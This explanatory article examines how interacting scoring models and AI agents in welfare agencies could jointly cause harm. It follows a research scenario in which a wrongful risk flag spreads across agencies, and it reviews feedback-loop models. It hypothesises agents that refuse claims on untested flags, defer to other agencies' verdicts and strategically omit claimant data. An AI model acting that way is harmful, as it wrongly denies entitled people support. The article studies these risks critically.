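# Collective harms from interacting AI systems in social welfare allocation

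## How AI takes part in deciding who gets public support

Social welfare allocation is the process by which public agencies decide who receives support, such as an income top-up, a disability benefit or a childcare subsidy, and how much. Officials have long made these decisions by applying written rules. Many agencies now also use software that estimates how likely a claim is to be wrong, and some plan for software that carries out whole tasks on its own. When several such systems work on the same people, their combined effect may hurt somebody even if each system does exactly what it was designed to do. A harm that arises from such an interaction, and that nobody intended in designing any one of the systems, is an emergent harm.

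The term "emergent" comes from research on complex systems. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), from the Berlin research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, uses it for behaviour of a whole system that nobody can deduce or explain from its individual parts. A harm in a welfare system can deserve the name without meeting this strict definition, because an analyst might well have foreseen the harm if it had been anyone's job to look at all the systems together.

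Agencies can delegate decisions to software in roughly three forms. A fixed rule, such as paying if household income is below a limit, gives the same result whenever the facts are the same. A scoring model is a statistical model, fitted to past cases, that gives each claim or claimant a number, such as an estimated risk of error or fraud. An official then decides what to do with the number, or a preset cut-off determines the action. An AI agent is a system, usually built on a large language model (the technology behind chatbots), that carries out a task over several steps with some autonomy and can use tools such as a database or an email account.

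### One claim, from application to appeal

Suppose a cleaner loses half her working hours and claims a monthly income top-up. She is the claimant, the person who applies for or receives the benefit.

The cleaner's claim starts with a form, and a fixed rule at this stage checks only completeness and dates. For example, Khaleej Times' *UAE families can get up to Dh350,000 for home damage* (2026) reports that under the August 2026 rules in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), families whose homes are damaged in a crisis have 30 days from the event to apply for aid. A scoring model has little to do yet, except perhaps sort incoming claims by how complicated they look. An AI agent would change this step the most. The cleaner would describe what had happened to her, and the agent would work out which benefit fits, fill in the form from existing government records and ask her only for what is missing.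 The UAE has adopted this approach as its design standard. Khaleej Times' *UAE launches unified guide for designing government services powered by Agentic AI* (2026) describes a guide that shifts the work of finding a service and following up on it from the customer to the government, though the assistant must get the customer's approval before it acts.

An agency can use a rule, a scoring model or an AI agent to help decide whether someone qualifies for support. A rule compares the applicant's income with the limit. A scoring model estimates a fact that the rule needs but the agency lacks. Where many people work for cash, for example, an agency may estimate a household's income from its housing and possessions, and the estimate will be wrong for some households however carefully the developers fit the model. An AI agent would read the regulations and the applicant's papers, work out which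 clauses apply and write down reasons. That helps with unusual cases that the rule's author didn't foresee, but it removes the guarantee that the same facts lead to the same answer. Brian Peltier is the chief AI officer of the Social Security Administration (SSA), the US body that runs federal pensions and disability benefits. He told a conference in June 2026, as MeriTalk reported, that agentic AI is "nondeterministic. It can do things that you may not expect".

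The agency then verifies what she has told it. A rule-based system matches her figures against the tax record and stops the claim if the two differ. A scoring model can rank the mismatches by how likely they are to matter. To explain a mismatch, an agent would fetch the record, find that her employer had reported two months' pay as one, and write to the employer. Quick access to records does not require an agent, though. *Social Security expands electronic health record sharing to speed up disability claims* (Robles, 2026) quotes an SSA official as saying that the agency can now get a claimant's medical records within seconds or minutes. This speed helps people waiting for money, but it also means that a mistake in another organisation's data can reach the claim just as quickly.

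Agencies build scoring models for risk scoring, which selects claims to investigate. Without a model, an agency might send an investigator every claim above a certain amount, or one claim in twenty at random. With one, it trains the model on old claims that investigators found to be right or wrong, scores the cleaner's claim and sends every claim that scores above a cut-off for extra checks. The score often leads to a risk flag, a mark such as "high risk" that a scoring model or official attaches to a claimant and that others may see. An AI agent handling her claim could treat the flag as one clue and check it against her bank statements. It could also accept the flag untested and refuse her claim on that basis, even though the developers meant the score as a reason to look more closely and no one decided to use it otherwise.

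A fixed rule calculates the payment amount from a schedule. A scoring model does not affect the amount, but it can affect the payment date, since an agency may hold the money while it looks into a high score. An AI agent could pay part of the award now and the rest when a missing document arrives, if the agency gave it that power. Delay can also lead to refusal. Under the UAE's crisis-aid rules, the ministry has seven working days to decide a complete application, and one it has not answered by then counts as rejected. With a long enough backlog, families would be refused without any official or model having decided their case.

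Some months later the agency reviews the cleaner's case. Under a rule-based system, everyone gets the same form once a year, and the payment stops if the form isn't returned. A scoring model selects cases for review, often using much the same data that was used to score the original claim. An agent could monitor the records continuously and adjust the payment on the day they change. In April 2026 the UAE's prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, described AI models as able to monitor changes and run a series of actions without human intervention, according to *Under directives of UAE President and in world first* (2026), a release from the state news agency WAM. For someone with irregular hours, this could mean a benefit that keeps up with her pay, or one that changes constantly.

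If the agency refuses or cuts an applicant's support, she can appeal. Fixed rules set the deadlines. Under the UAE scheme, a family has 15 days to file a grievance and a committee has 30 days to rule, after which the decision is final. So far, software has helped mostly with paperwork. An inventory of AI uses published by the Social Security Administration (2024) includes image recognition that flags duplicate documents, so that staff spend less time preparing for hearings. An AI agent could assemble the whole file and draft the ruling. Whoever decides the appeal, a successful one does not automatically correct the other systems involved. The scoring model will go on as before unless somebody adds the corrected case to its training data, and other agencies that saw the risk flag will keep seeing it unless somebody tells them about the correction.

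### Wrongful refusals, wrongful awards and people who never claim

An agency can make two kinds of error in the cleaner's case. A wrongful refusal, which research on targeting calls an exclusion error, denies or cuts support to someone who is entitled to it. A wrongful award, or inclusion error, gives support to someone who is not. Changing the cut-off on a risk score reduces one error but increases the other. If the agency lowers the cut-off, more claims go to extra checks, which catch more wrongful awards but also delay or deny support to more honest claimants who cannot produce a document in time.

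An agency's error statistics leave out a third quantity, take-up, which is the share of entitled people who claim a benefit. Suppose 1,000 people in a town are entitled to the cleaner's benefit and 700 claim it, so take-up is 70%, and the agency wrongly refuses 50 of the 700. If those 50 don't apply the next year, take-up falls to 65%. At the same error rate, the agency now wrongly refuses about 46 people, so its record looks better even though fewer people get the support the law promises them.

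Some people don't claim benefits they are entitled to because they don't know the benefits exist, are unsure whether they qualify or find the rules too hard to follow. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) lists these and other reasons from earlier work on administrative burden, and matches each to something an AI agent working for the claimant could do about it. This is one reason to expect take-up to change in the next few years.

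### Three ways for separate systems to go wrong together

A feedback loop is a cycle in which decisions change people's behaviour or the data recorded about them, and the changed data shape later decisions. For example, a scoring model might give slightly too high scores to claims from the cleaner's district. Investigators then check more claims there and so find more mistakes. Those findings go into the next round of training data, and the district's scores rise further, although its residents make no more mistakes than anyone else and the developers and investigators have all done their work properly.

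Distribution shift is a change in the population or its data that makes a model built on earlier data less accurate. For example, an agency might have fitted its model when nearly every claimant had one employer and one monthly wage. Many claimants then take up delivery work and receive small payments for it at odd hours. In the old data that pattern mostly meant undeclared income, so the model scores these workers as risky until somebody refits it.

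Decisions by different agencies are correlated when they tend to be right or wrong about the same people. If the cleaner's employer reports her pay wrongly to the tax office, and the housing office, the childcare office and the income-support office all read the tax record, all three may refuse her in the same month. If the offices made mistakes independently, she would probably still get help from the other two when one wrongly refused her. Exclusion everywhere occurs when every agency or programme that could have helped a person wrongly refuses them. The error rates of the individual offices do not show how many people are in this situation.

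### Where deployment stands in late 2026

Scoring models are an established part of benefit administration. Darius and colleagues name a fraud-prediction algorithm in Sweden, one at CNAF, the French family benefits fund, and the model the United Kingdom applied to advances of Universal Credit, its main working-age benefit. They chose these as problem cases in December 2025, and agencies do change or withdraw such models, so the list is not a guide to what is in use today. The best-known failures also provide little direct evidence about how systems interact. In an opinion piece on the UAE's plans, Ramos, a former assistant director-general of UNESCO, and Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian digital minister, observe that automated welfare scandals in the Netherlands, Australia and the United States each involved a single system within a single agency.

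Darius and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, no agency had yet deployed a multi-agent system (several interacting agents) in social welfare. If that has since changed, it seems most likely to have happened through government programmes in the UAE or the United States.

In April 2026 the UAE government announced that within two years it would move half of its sectors and services to agentic AI for "autonomous execution and decision-making". According to WAM's report of the announcement, the same Cabinet meeting approved a policy under which government bodies collect data once and share it. In May the Cabinet approved a first list of services in four categories, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves roles, responsibilities framework* (2026). Income support could fall under one of these, "Citizens' Services", but the May announcement names no benefit.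 WAM's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase* (2026) reports that, as of September, the first phase had consisted of training, surveying services and setting priorities, and that the projects themselves would launch in the next phase.

The strategy that the Cabinet approved on 25 November describes a transition to models "supported by" agentic AI across half of operations, services and procedures, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). This is looser than the April wording. A financial-sector technology chief interviewed for Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* had called 50% achievable if it counts AI-assisted services, but expected trust and accountability to keep limiting fully autonomous decisions in complex areas. The public-facing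 agent, Mira, is due in March 2027. It will begin with work permits, passports, health care and education, according to The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026).

Two other Emirati systems partly match the case of interacting AI systems allocating welfare. The Cabinet has an advisory system of 32 specialised AI assistants, described in The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026), but they review policy and legislation for ministers. A heart-disease charity that operates under the Ministry of Community Empowerment uses a single agent, Moeen, to organise requests for aid. It had handled only 44 cases between August and mid-October, preparing the files for review, according to Al Bayan's *«معين» يوظف الذكاء الاصطناعي لتنظيم طلبات المساعدات الخيرية* (2026).

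At the SSA, discussion of agentic AI is well ahead of its deployment. Peltier said in June that agentic AI was ready for use in agencies' missions, given governance and constant testing. His frontline staff's everyday tool is a chatbot that searches the agency's policy documents and links to the passage it relied on. In August the agency asked the public for ideas on an AI strategy, but the Social Security Administration's *Request for Information (RFI)* (2026) is expressly for planning purposes only. According to FedScoop's *SSA seeks direction for new enterprise AI strategy*, the agency's September 2025 strategy does not mention agents, and its latest inventory of AI uses contains one agentic entry, a coding aid for developers that was not yet in service. Some software is closer to the decision, including a tool for analysing medical records that the SSA intends to improve with money from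 a federal modernisation fund, according to the Technology Modernization Fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing*. The fund describes the tool as support for processing claims and does not describe an agent deciding them.

Elsewhere, governments are piloting AI at the edge of the process. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions went to tender in January 2026 for a conversational agent to work out what callers want and route them, according to TechRadar's *UK Government department to use AI in benefits claims*. More than half of US federal agencies are planning agent pilots, but fewer than a third have a framework for overseeing them, according to the trade-press article *AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall* (PYMNTS, 2026). The article also cites a World Economic Forum exercise in which the government functions readiest for agents were booking appointments,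 validating documents and giving out information.

Nothing the UAE and the SSA had announced by late November 2026 contradicts the December 2025 statement. Counter-examples may still exist, since welfare agencies in India, Australia and much of Europe could have linked agents without attracting notice abroad.

However, systems can act on each other's outputs without being agents, and links of this kind are already in place or on order. The UAE's FedAI platform will let federal bodies share the agents they build, which saves money but would also spread a fault in a shared agent to every body that uses it. The SSA has opened its policy chatbot to other applications within the agency, so a wrong answer about a rule could appear in several of them. Some links don't involve AI. The UAE's crisis aid for damaged homes is open only to families who already receive federal or local social support.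 If a scoring model or an official wrongly refuses a family that support, the family is also excluded from the crisis aid, even when the eligibility rule is applied exactly as written.

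## A scenario in which one wrong risk flag becomes a shared score

Researchers cannot observe what happens when linked AI agents run a benefit until an agency sets up such a system, so Darius and colleagues wrote a scenario. They combined research on how software agents influence each other with the record of older automated systems that had harmed people, and worked out what could follow in a welfare system run largely by agents. The sequence ends in what they call implicit social scoring, a rating of people that affects their chances in life. The EU bans some forms of deliberate social scoring, but nobody would have designed this rating or decided to introduce it.

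Germany's research ministry funded the study as part of a project on systemic and existential risks from AI. In a companion scenario, trading agents in electricity grids copy one another's bids. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov call the welfare scenario prospective and do not claim that the agent systems or the harms are inevitable.

### A welfare system with agents on both sides

In the scenario, the government's AI agents check and approve claims, make regular payments and periodically ask for new evidence. They also investigate fraud and impose penalties. The benefits include pensions, health insurance, child benefit and housing allowances. Each claimant also has an agent, a "digital twin" that represents her and has her authority to claim what the law guarantees her. Much of the claims process therefore takes place between software agents.

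A few human supervisors remain to monitor the agents' performance, handle appeals and step in when an agent is uncertain or behaves oddly. Darius and colleagues don't expect them to prevent much harm. A supervisor with a heavy workload and a budget to meet has strong reasons to accept what the agents produce, and agents that learn from her responses will learn that she rewards speed and consistency.

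The agencies' agents share data sources, interfaces, performance measures and a chain of command, so a habit formed in one department can reach the others quickly. The UAE already plans to collect data once and share it between government bodies, which would supply the common data. Claimants' agents belong to looser networks of families, neighbours, colleagues and online groups, where habits spread more slowly. The agencies therefore drift towards a single view of a person, while claimants react in many different ways.

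### From one agency's flag to every agency's view

Darius and colleagues do not follow an individual through the stages, so this section applies each stage to the cleaner who lost half her working hours. Suppose she is entitled to her income top-up and every figure her agent submits is correct.

The agency's agent runs her data through a scoring model, which returns a set of scores and recommends what to do next. The law does not let the model use her ethnicity, gender or religion directly, but the model can use her postcode, schooling or household size, which are correlated with the forbidden traits. A model fitted to predict fraud will pick up these correlations if they improve its predictions, even though no developer wanted it to. Lawyers and computer scientists call this proxy discrimination. The cleaner lives in a poor district with many migrant families, shares a flat with her sister's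 household and received a housing allowance two years ago. These facts are all true and harmless, but together they push her score over the cut-off, and the agent marks her "high risk".

The error can last because hardly anyone can detect it. The developers cannot easily tell which combinations of variables act as proxies. The cleaner knows only that her claim is slow, and she can't send in a hundred slightly different applications to find out why.

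This first stage has good support. Work on discrimination through correlated variables is well established, and Darius and colleagues also cite SyRI, a Dutch fraud-detection system that officially left out ethnicity and gender but used place of residence, household size and benefit receipt. They give no figure for how often a given model would be wrong about people like the cleaner, which would have to be measured.

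When the cleaner asks for help with her rent, the housing office receives the label "high risk" but not the data behind it, the model's design or its error rate. The housing agent records the flag alongside her age and address and treats it as the same kind of fact. Darius and colleagues compare this to an information cascade, in which people accept an early judgement and pass it on whether or not it was accurate. Even if an investigator at the income-support agency clears the cleaner six weeks later, the flag can stay in her housing file. She doesn't ask for its removal because nobody has told her it exists.

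The transfer of a flag between agencies separates this scenario from ordinary unfairness in a single model, but the evidence for it is thinner. The evidence cited is a brief that the UN special rapporteur on extreme poverty submitted to the court hearing the SyRI case. The brief reportedly said that agencies could pass SyRI's assessments to bodies such as employment services and tax authorities. This shows a way for flags to spread, but not how many later decisions depended on a shared flag or whether the officials who received one checked it first.

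At the third stage, the agencies come to agree about the cleaner. The childcare office has never seen her flag, but its agent reads the same registers and uses a similar scoring method, so it also rates her as risky. When the income-support agency reviews her case after six months, its agent finds that two other agencies have a poor view of her and treats this as confirmation, although nobody has learned anything new about her.

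That example involves two mechanisms, which Darius and colleagues tend to treat as one. Agencies that use the same data and similar models will make the same mistakes even if they never communicate. Agencies that can see each other's verdicts may also defer to them. Elsewhere in the study, however, Darius and colleagues define a separate risk, "strong coupling", by deference alone. If the agencies stopped passing flags to each other, the deference would end, but the childcare office would still misjudge the cleaner. If the childcare office switched to independent data, it would probably judge her correctly by itself, but the other agencies' flags could still lead it to change its judgment. The scenario doesn't include an estimate of how many people would end up in her position.

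### What research on norms adds

Darius and colleagues explain the agencies' agreement mainly through norms. They start from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which people follow a social norm because they expect others to follow it, to believe that everyone should, and perhaps to sanction those who don't. Among the agencies' agents, the norm would be a working rule, such as a threshold or a preferred risk indicator, that begins in one department and becomes the accepted way to judge a claimant.

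Darius and colleagues draw on a 2024 review of the field by Cordova and colleagues, which describes four ways such a rule can spread. A leading agent can collect feedback and broadcast a rule to the others, agents can imitate a successful peer, they can learn from their own interactions with each other, and rewards or penalties can push the remaining agents to conform. Darius and colleagues expect all four to work quickly in a government hierarchy, where a few central offices connect to everyone else. A rule established early is then hard to dislodge, because agents filter out the evidence against it.

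Little of this research studied anything like a benefits agency. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) distinguishes work on institutional norms from work on norms that arise bottom-up from repeated local interaction and count as established once enough agents follow them. Darius and colleagues draw on both, since their agencies have laws and service directives as well as habits. A finding about habits may not hold for agents that can also consult a statute. *A Norm Emergence Framework for Normative MAS* (2020), a position paper on multi-agent systems, describes the agents in bottom-up studies as typically using simplistic decision-making mechanisms.

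Whether a norm takes hold also depends on conditions that the scenario leaves unstated. In the simulations of *Social Norm Diffusion in Societies* (2026), a new norm could emerge only if the network had a suitable structure, which was a "small world", where most links are local but a few shortcuts keep everyone close together. Even then, whether the population adopted the new norm depended on how conformist its members were and how convenient the norm was. Darius and colleagues also describe government networks as small worlds, but with dominant hubs, which the standard small-world model used in those simulations lacks. They don't estimate how strongly one agency's agent would conform to another's. *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies* (2024) supports their argument more, because its simulated language-model agents always developed norms. However, one of those norms was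 a ban on smoking indoors, and a shared opinion about whom to distrust may spread differently.

Claimants' agents learn which phrasing gets a claim through and which data to leave out. Sometimes one finds a loophole, which spreads to neighbouring agents until the agencies close it. Agencies' agents may then treat a polished or incomplete application as a sign that something is wrong. Suppose the cleaner's agent has learned from other agents in her building that it is safer not to volunteer details about relatives. It leaves out her sister's earnings, which the form does not ask for. The housing agent can see those earnings in the tax record and lowers its assessment of her.

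People with money and technical knowledge can keep their agents separate from the rest of their digital lives. Someone who depends on public programmes can't, because school grants, food support and subsidised sports clubs all leave records in government systems. A programme meant to include a family also adds to the data a model may later use to score that family. All this is reasonable conjecture. Darius and colleagues support it with analogies with human social networks and the experience of SyRI, but offer no observations of claimants' agents.

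### From a shared flag to people who stop claiming

Once the agencies agree about the cleaner, their shared judgment begins to affect who gets what. Investigators spend their time on people with flags, who wait longer and produce more documents, while people without flags may get quicker treatment. The agencies' agents pursue a narrow target such as efficiency or detected fraud, and few are also constrained to be fair. If the housing agent refuses the cleaner, it records a saving whether or not the refusal was correct, and a mistake shows up in its records only if she appeals and wins.

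The extra checks also set off a feedback loop in which a district looks riskier because investigators visit it more often. Darius and colleagues draw this loop from published research on feedback in automated decisions, and they add that the Dutch government used SyRI only in poor neighbourhoods. The mechanism is well understood, but one retrained scoring model is enough to produce it, without AI agents or norms. If several agencies share records, though, one agency's extra checks could raise all of their scores.

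They also claim that as the agents settle into a routine, fairness comes to mean not departing from it, and the agents treat an unexpectedly honest "high-risk" claimant as noise. This is harder to accept as it stands, because the outcome depends on the system's design. If developers fed successful appeals back into the training data, the cleaner's case would count against the model's earlier judgement.

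At the fifth stage, called marginalisation, the flagged people change their behaviour after repeated document requests, delays, home inspections and even checks on their post. Some move house, some claim less and some change how they write to the authorities. The cleaner gives up on the rent allowance and moves into a cheaper room. Her change of address enters the records, where a scoring model may treat it as one more anomaly. If many people do the same, their behaviour may become the new normal against which the models compare everyone else, and in the scenario this turns out badly for them as well.

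If fewer people claim, an agency may conclude that fewer people need help and cut the programme's budget and staff. An audit of one model's accuracy would not catch this fall in take-up, because every decision the agency still makes could be correct.

For this stage, Darius and colleagues cite no evidence about claimants, only a general classification of emergence. This is a serious gap because the rest of the chain depends on people withdrawing, and the scenario's own assumptions make withdrawal less certain. The cleaner has an agent to claim what she is owed. It doesn't tire of forms, and it could appeal against every refusal within minutes. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan expect such agents to remove many of the obstacles that keep people from claiming now. For the scenario to hold, claimants must fear attention from the state enough to tell their agents not to claim, even though claiming would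 take less effort. Darius and colleagues do say that people with flags would hesitate to challenge decisions for fear of more scrutiny, but they don't discuss how the lower effort might encourage people to claim.

The final stage is a loss of trust. Officials see it as proof of fairness that they followed the procedure and that their models agree. Claimants get decisions without reasons and conclude that the decisions are arbitrary. Each bad encounter strengthens both opinions. The cleaner tells her agent to stop answering official messages and advises her niece not to apply for anything. Her agent and others like it can leave the system on their owners' behalf. Eventually officials and citizens no longer have a shared basis for arguing about who deserves support, which Darius and colleagues describe as an erosion of democracy. They think individual appeals would not be enough to repair it.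 They put their hope in organised public pressure, but expect agencies to resist it because admitting a failure means paying for audits, retraining and perhaps a new system.

Past systems partly support this stage of the scenario. People caught up in the Dutch system SyRI reported feeling like second-class citizens, Australia's Robodebt debt-recovery scheme damaged trust in the institutions that ran it, and thousands of Italian teachers objected to an algorithm that assigned them to schools. But the Dutch and Italian cases went to court and a royal commission investigated Robodebt, which is evidence against the idea that distrust ends in resignation. Each case also concerned a single system that people could identify and oppose. A score shared by a dozen agencies would be harder to campaign against, so these precedents don't settle whether distrust of it would end in resignation.

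### The four risks and where they fit

Darius and colleagues draw four risks from the scenario and define them in general terms, so that they could apply outside welfare. "Agents" in these definitions can include people.

Discriminatory resource allocation means that a system of interacting AI that distributes something develops a pattern of discrimination against some of the agents in it. In the cleaner's case, the discrimination is the extra scrutiny and the refused rent allowance. Initial signal propagation means that the system reinforces and spreads early decisions, including wrong ones, until they become systematic mistakes, as her first flag did.

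Strategic misalignment occurs when each agent adapts rationally to the system's behaviour and, by adapting, strengthens that behaviour. The cleaner's agent does not disclose her sister's earnings because agencies are suspicious, which gives the agencies one more reason for suspicion. Persuading either side to behave more sensibly would not help, because both are already acting rationally. Emergent distrust occurs when some agents stop trusting the rest and leave, which destroys the system or deprives it of legitimacy.

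The study lists 17 risks in seven categories. Three come from worked examples of emergence, six from a review of earlier research, and four from each scenario. The welfare risks fall into four categories. Discriminatory allocation is a resource-management risk, alongside the overuse of a shared resource. Initial signal propagation is the only start-up risk, meaning one that depends on what happens early in a system's life. Strategic misalignment is grouped with herding and strong coupling as a "limit" risk, where a system settles over time on a bad course. Emergent distrust is the only exit risk. The remaining categories cover communication, the forming of hostile coalitions, and "complexification", where simple risks combine into something larger. A lack of system-level safety, one of the complexification risks, is close to the concern behind the whole welfare scenario because it describes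 individually safe agents producing unsafe behaviour together.

The categories work as a checklist but would work badly for counting incidents, because some refer to a time in the system's life, some to what is at stake and some to what agents do. The cleaner's case alone would fall under four of them.

Darius and colleagues also classify the stages by type of emergence, using the scheme in Fromm's *Types and Forms of Emergence* (2005). In Type I, the parts produce the behaviour of the whole, but the whole does not affect the parts, as with the gears of a clock. In Type II it does, as when a flock influences the flight of each bird. The result is stable if this influence dampens changes and unstable if it amplifies them, as in a fashion or a price bubble. Type III involves several feedback loops at once, often a mixture of amplifying and damping ones, or agents that adapt. Type IV covers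 wholly new kinds of system, such as life and culture, and the welfare scenario doesn't use it.

In the welfare scenario, Darius and colleagues classify the loop in which skewed allocation makes the system even more opaque as Type II. They see the combination of agreement and allocation as a move towards Type III, where they also place marginalisation and the loss of trust.

Fromm rates Type II as predictable in principle, at least by simulation, and Type III as chaotic or not predictable at all, so there would be little point in simulating the scenario in detail if it belonged to Type III. But nearly every loop in it amplifies. Fromm's examples of unstable Type II include people who imitate one another until the group loses the information its members had, markets that lock in an early leader, and slums that form as better-off residents leave. These are much closer to the cleaner's story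 than his Type III examples, which include animal coat patterns and stock markets that swing between boom and correction. The scenario contains damping forces, such as agencies closing loopholes and citizens protesting, but they play a small part. Darius and colleagues can reply that the loops are many and the agents adapt, which also fits Fromm's description of Type III, but Type II still seems a better fit for the first four stages, so simulating them could teach us something.

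### What a scenario is good for

Darius and colleagues define risk, in the technical sense, as an estimate based on the probability of an event and the extent of its impact. They give neither for the welfare scenario, and they don't say how many claimants would get a wrong flag, how many agencies would act on one, or how long the process would take. They describe the work as identifying risks, which is fair, but nobody can use it to decide whether this danger deserves more money than, say, ordinary errors in a single model.

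The missing numbers matter more because each stage depends on the one before. If each of the five steps between the six stages had an 80% chance of happening, the chance of reaching the last stage from the first would be about one in three. At 50% a step, it would be about 3%. These figures are invented to show how the probability falls as steps are added, even though a detailed story tends to feel more likely as it grows longer. The boundaries between the stages are also loose. In their closing summary, Darius and colleagues drop marginalisation as a separate stage and count loss of trust and social fragmentation separately.

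However, the cleaner has lost her rent allowance by the fourth stage, whether or not democracy erodes afterwards. Readers who find the ending exaggerated can still take the first half seriously.

They also developed a graphical notation called Agentology and used it to draw the scenario as boxes joined by arrows. A solid arrow means that one process comes before another, and a dashed arrow means that a later process affects an earlier one. They acknowledge that the notation so far has "a syntax but not semantics", meaning that it has rules for drawing a diagram but none for calculating anything from it. A dashed arrow therefore doesn't show whether an effect will level off or keep growing. Suppose 100 extra checks in the cleaner's district turn up enough mistakes to prompt 50 more, which prompt 25 more, and so on. The extra checks would level off at 200 in total. If each round were instead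 20% larger than the last, the checks would increase until the agency ran out of investigators.

The paper leaves prevention out of scope and calls it a highly important question for future work. But an agency could break the chain, for example by attaching an expiry date and an error rate to every flag, or by checking a random sample of claims so that the training data do not come only from suspects. The scenario gives no way to compare such measures, and its account of self-reinforcing agreement might suggest that only a political movement would help.

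SyRI, Robodebt and the Italian teacher algorithm were also far simpler than a population of agents that negotiate and learn, and Darius and colleagues acknowledge that they are extrapolating from them. Agents might do worse because they act faster and on more data. They might also do better, since an agent that can read a case file can question a flag, unlike a fixed formula. We can't tell from the older cases which effect would be stronger.

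A scenario can draw attention to something nobody is looking for. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, an essay reposted on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, opens with an invented disaster in July 2028. A minor bug sends one set of agents looking for spare servers, other agents mistake the demand for an attack, and the trouble spreads to electricity, traffic and stock markets while every agent does what it is meant to do. The author concedes that experts could quibble with the details but argues that the biggest obstacle may be a lack of imagination. The author also notes that most published work on the risks of AI agents concerns protecting one organisation, because organisations pay for that, which leaves governments to examine what happens between organisations.

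The welfare scenario fits that description well. Each agency can audit its own model, but no audit would show that a second office had treated a flag as a fact, or that a third had cut its budget because frightened people stopped applying. By writing the sequence down, Darius and colleagues turned a vague unease about connected systems into separate claims that people can check before the systems fully exist.

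### Testing the links one at a time

Any link in the chain can fail while the others hold, so each needs its own test. The table splits the third stage into the two mechanisms that the scenario combines and lists the effect on budgets in a separate row.

| Link in the chain | Evidence that could test it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary data about a claimant lead to a wrong risk flag | An audit that compares error rates between groups, using claims that investigators check at random |
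| Other agencies act on the flag as if it were a fact | Logs of data transfers and case files, of the kind that an official inquiry can obtain |
| Agencies make the same mistake because their data and models are alike | Running several agencies' models on the same set of cases and measuring how far their errors overlap, with a mathematical model of the consequences |
| An agent changes its judgement after seeing another agency's verdict | A laboratory test in which agents assess identical files with and without another agency's flag |
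| Extra checks produce data that justify more checks | Simulation of repeated retraining, and a comparison of targeted checks with random ones in the same district |
| People with flags stop claiming what they are entitled to | Field studies of claims before and after a change in checks, compared with places where nothing changed |
| Agencies mistake fewer claims for less need and cut the budget | Planning documents and budgets set against independent surveys of poverty and take-up |
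| Claimants lose trust and their agents leave the system | Surveys that follow the same people over time, together with records of appeals and of what claimants told their agents to do |

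## Models of feedback between decisions and the people they affect

Researchers can use mathematical models to study some feedback loops in the welfare scenario before any agency connects its AI agents. In one loop, extra checks lead to more checks. In another, frightened claimants stay away, which makes need look smaller. A model can show when such a loop dies down or keeps growing. It can prove that a harm follows from certain assumptions, but only data from a real benefits office can show whether those assumptions hold there.

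### Investigators find errors only where they look

Suppose an agency pays benefits in two districts, North and South, with 1,000 claims each. In both districts 10% of claims are wrong, but the agency doesn't know this. It has only its past records, which list 60 wrong claims in North and 40 in South, perhaps because North once had a more diligent investigator. The agency can check 200 claims a round.

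If the agency divides the checks in proportion to the records, North gets 120 and South gets 80. Investigators find 12 wrong claims in North and 8 in South, so the records are now 72 and 48, still 60:40. The same thing happens in the next round. The new data seem to confirm that North is the worse district, although the gap in findings comes entirely from the gap in checks.

If the agency instead sends all 200 checks to the "riskier" district, North, investigators find 20 wrong claims there in every round and none in South, where they no longer check. The gap between the two districts' records therefore grows by 20 wrong claims each round.

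| How the agency places 200 checks | Wrong claims found per round (North, South) | North's share of all records after 1 round | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to past records | 12, 8 | 60% | 60% |
| All in the district with more records | 20, 0 | 67% | 87% |
| Half in each district | 10, 10 | 58% | 53% |

These are averages, and chance matters too. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the effect of chance on police patrols using an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each of two areas. Each day somebody draws a ball at random, and a police officer visits the area of that colour. The ball goes back, and if the officer discovers a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in. The mix of colours represents the system's current estimate of where crime happens.

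When the two areas have equal crime rates, the mix of balls in the urn settles at a random value whose distribution depends only on the starting balls. With 60 red and 40 black balls, the final share of red averages 60% and typically lands within about five percentage points of that. With 6 and 4, the average is the same but the typical deviation is about 15 points. A new programme with few records could therefore settle on a lopsided split by chance, and further patrolling would not correct it.

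The result is stronger when the rates differ. If a visit uncovers crime 10% of the time in one area and 11% in the other, in the long run the officer goes only to the second area, with probability one. This happens even though the system allocates visits in proportion to the records and has no rule that concentrates them in one area.

The long-run outcome can take decades to appear, though. Suppose North's true error rate is 10% and South's is 11%, with the same 60:40 records and 200 checks. South's records would take more than 300 rounds just to catch up with North's, which is over 25 years at one round a month. A larger gap shortens the process. Ensign and colleagues simulated 1,000 days of patrols using estimates of drug crime in Oakland, California, where the busiest region had about 3.7 incidents a day and the next had 2.8. Patrols matched to those rates would send 56.7% of officers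 to the busiest region, but the simulated system ended up sending all of them there.

An agency that only wanted to catch as many wrong claims as possible would send every check to the district with the higher error rate. Ensign and colleagues assume a different goal, that an area's share of the police should match its share of the crime, and some readers will reject it. But a one-point difference in error rates seems a poor reason for one district's residents to bear every home visit. Maximizing detection this way also requires the agency to know which district has the higher rate, and in the equal-rates example it would confidently and wrongly conclude that one district's rate was higher.

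The feedback loop weakens when an agency also receives information that doesn't come from its own checks. In policing, this includes crimes that residents report. In a benefits office, it might include a claimant's call to correct her own income. When reports carry half the weight in the records, the formula from Ensign and colleagues gives the 10% area about 46% of visits, close to its fair share of 48%. When reports carry a tenth of the weight, the area gets about 38%. The runaway result therefore depends heavily on the agency having almost no information beyond its own checks. The formula also assumes that reports match the true rates, which may not hold for tip-offs about neighbours.

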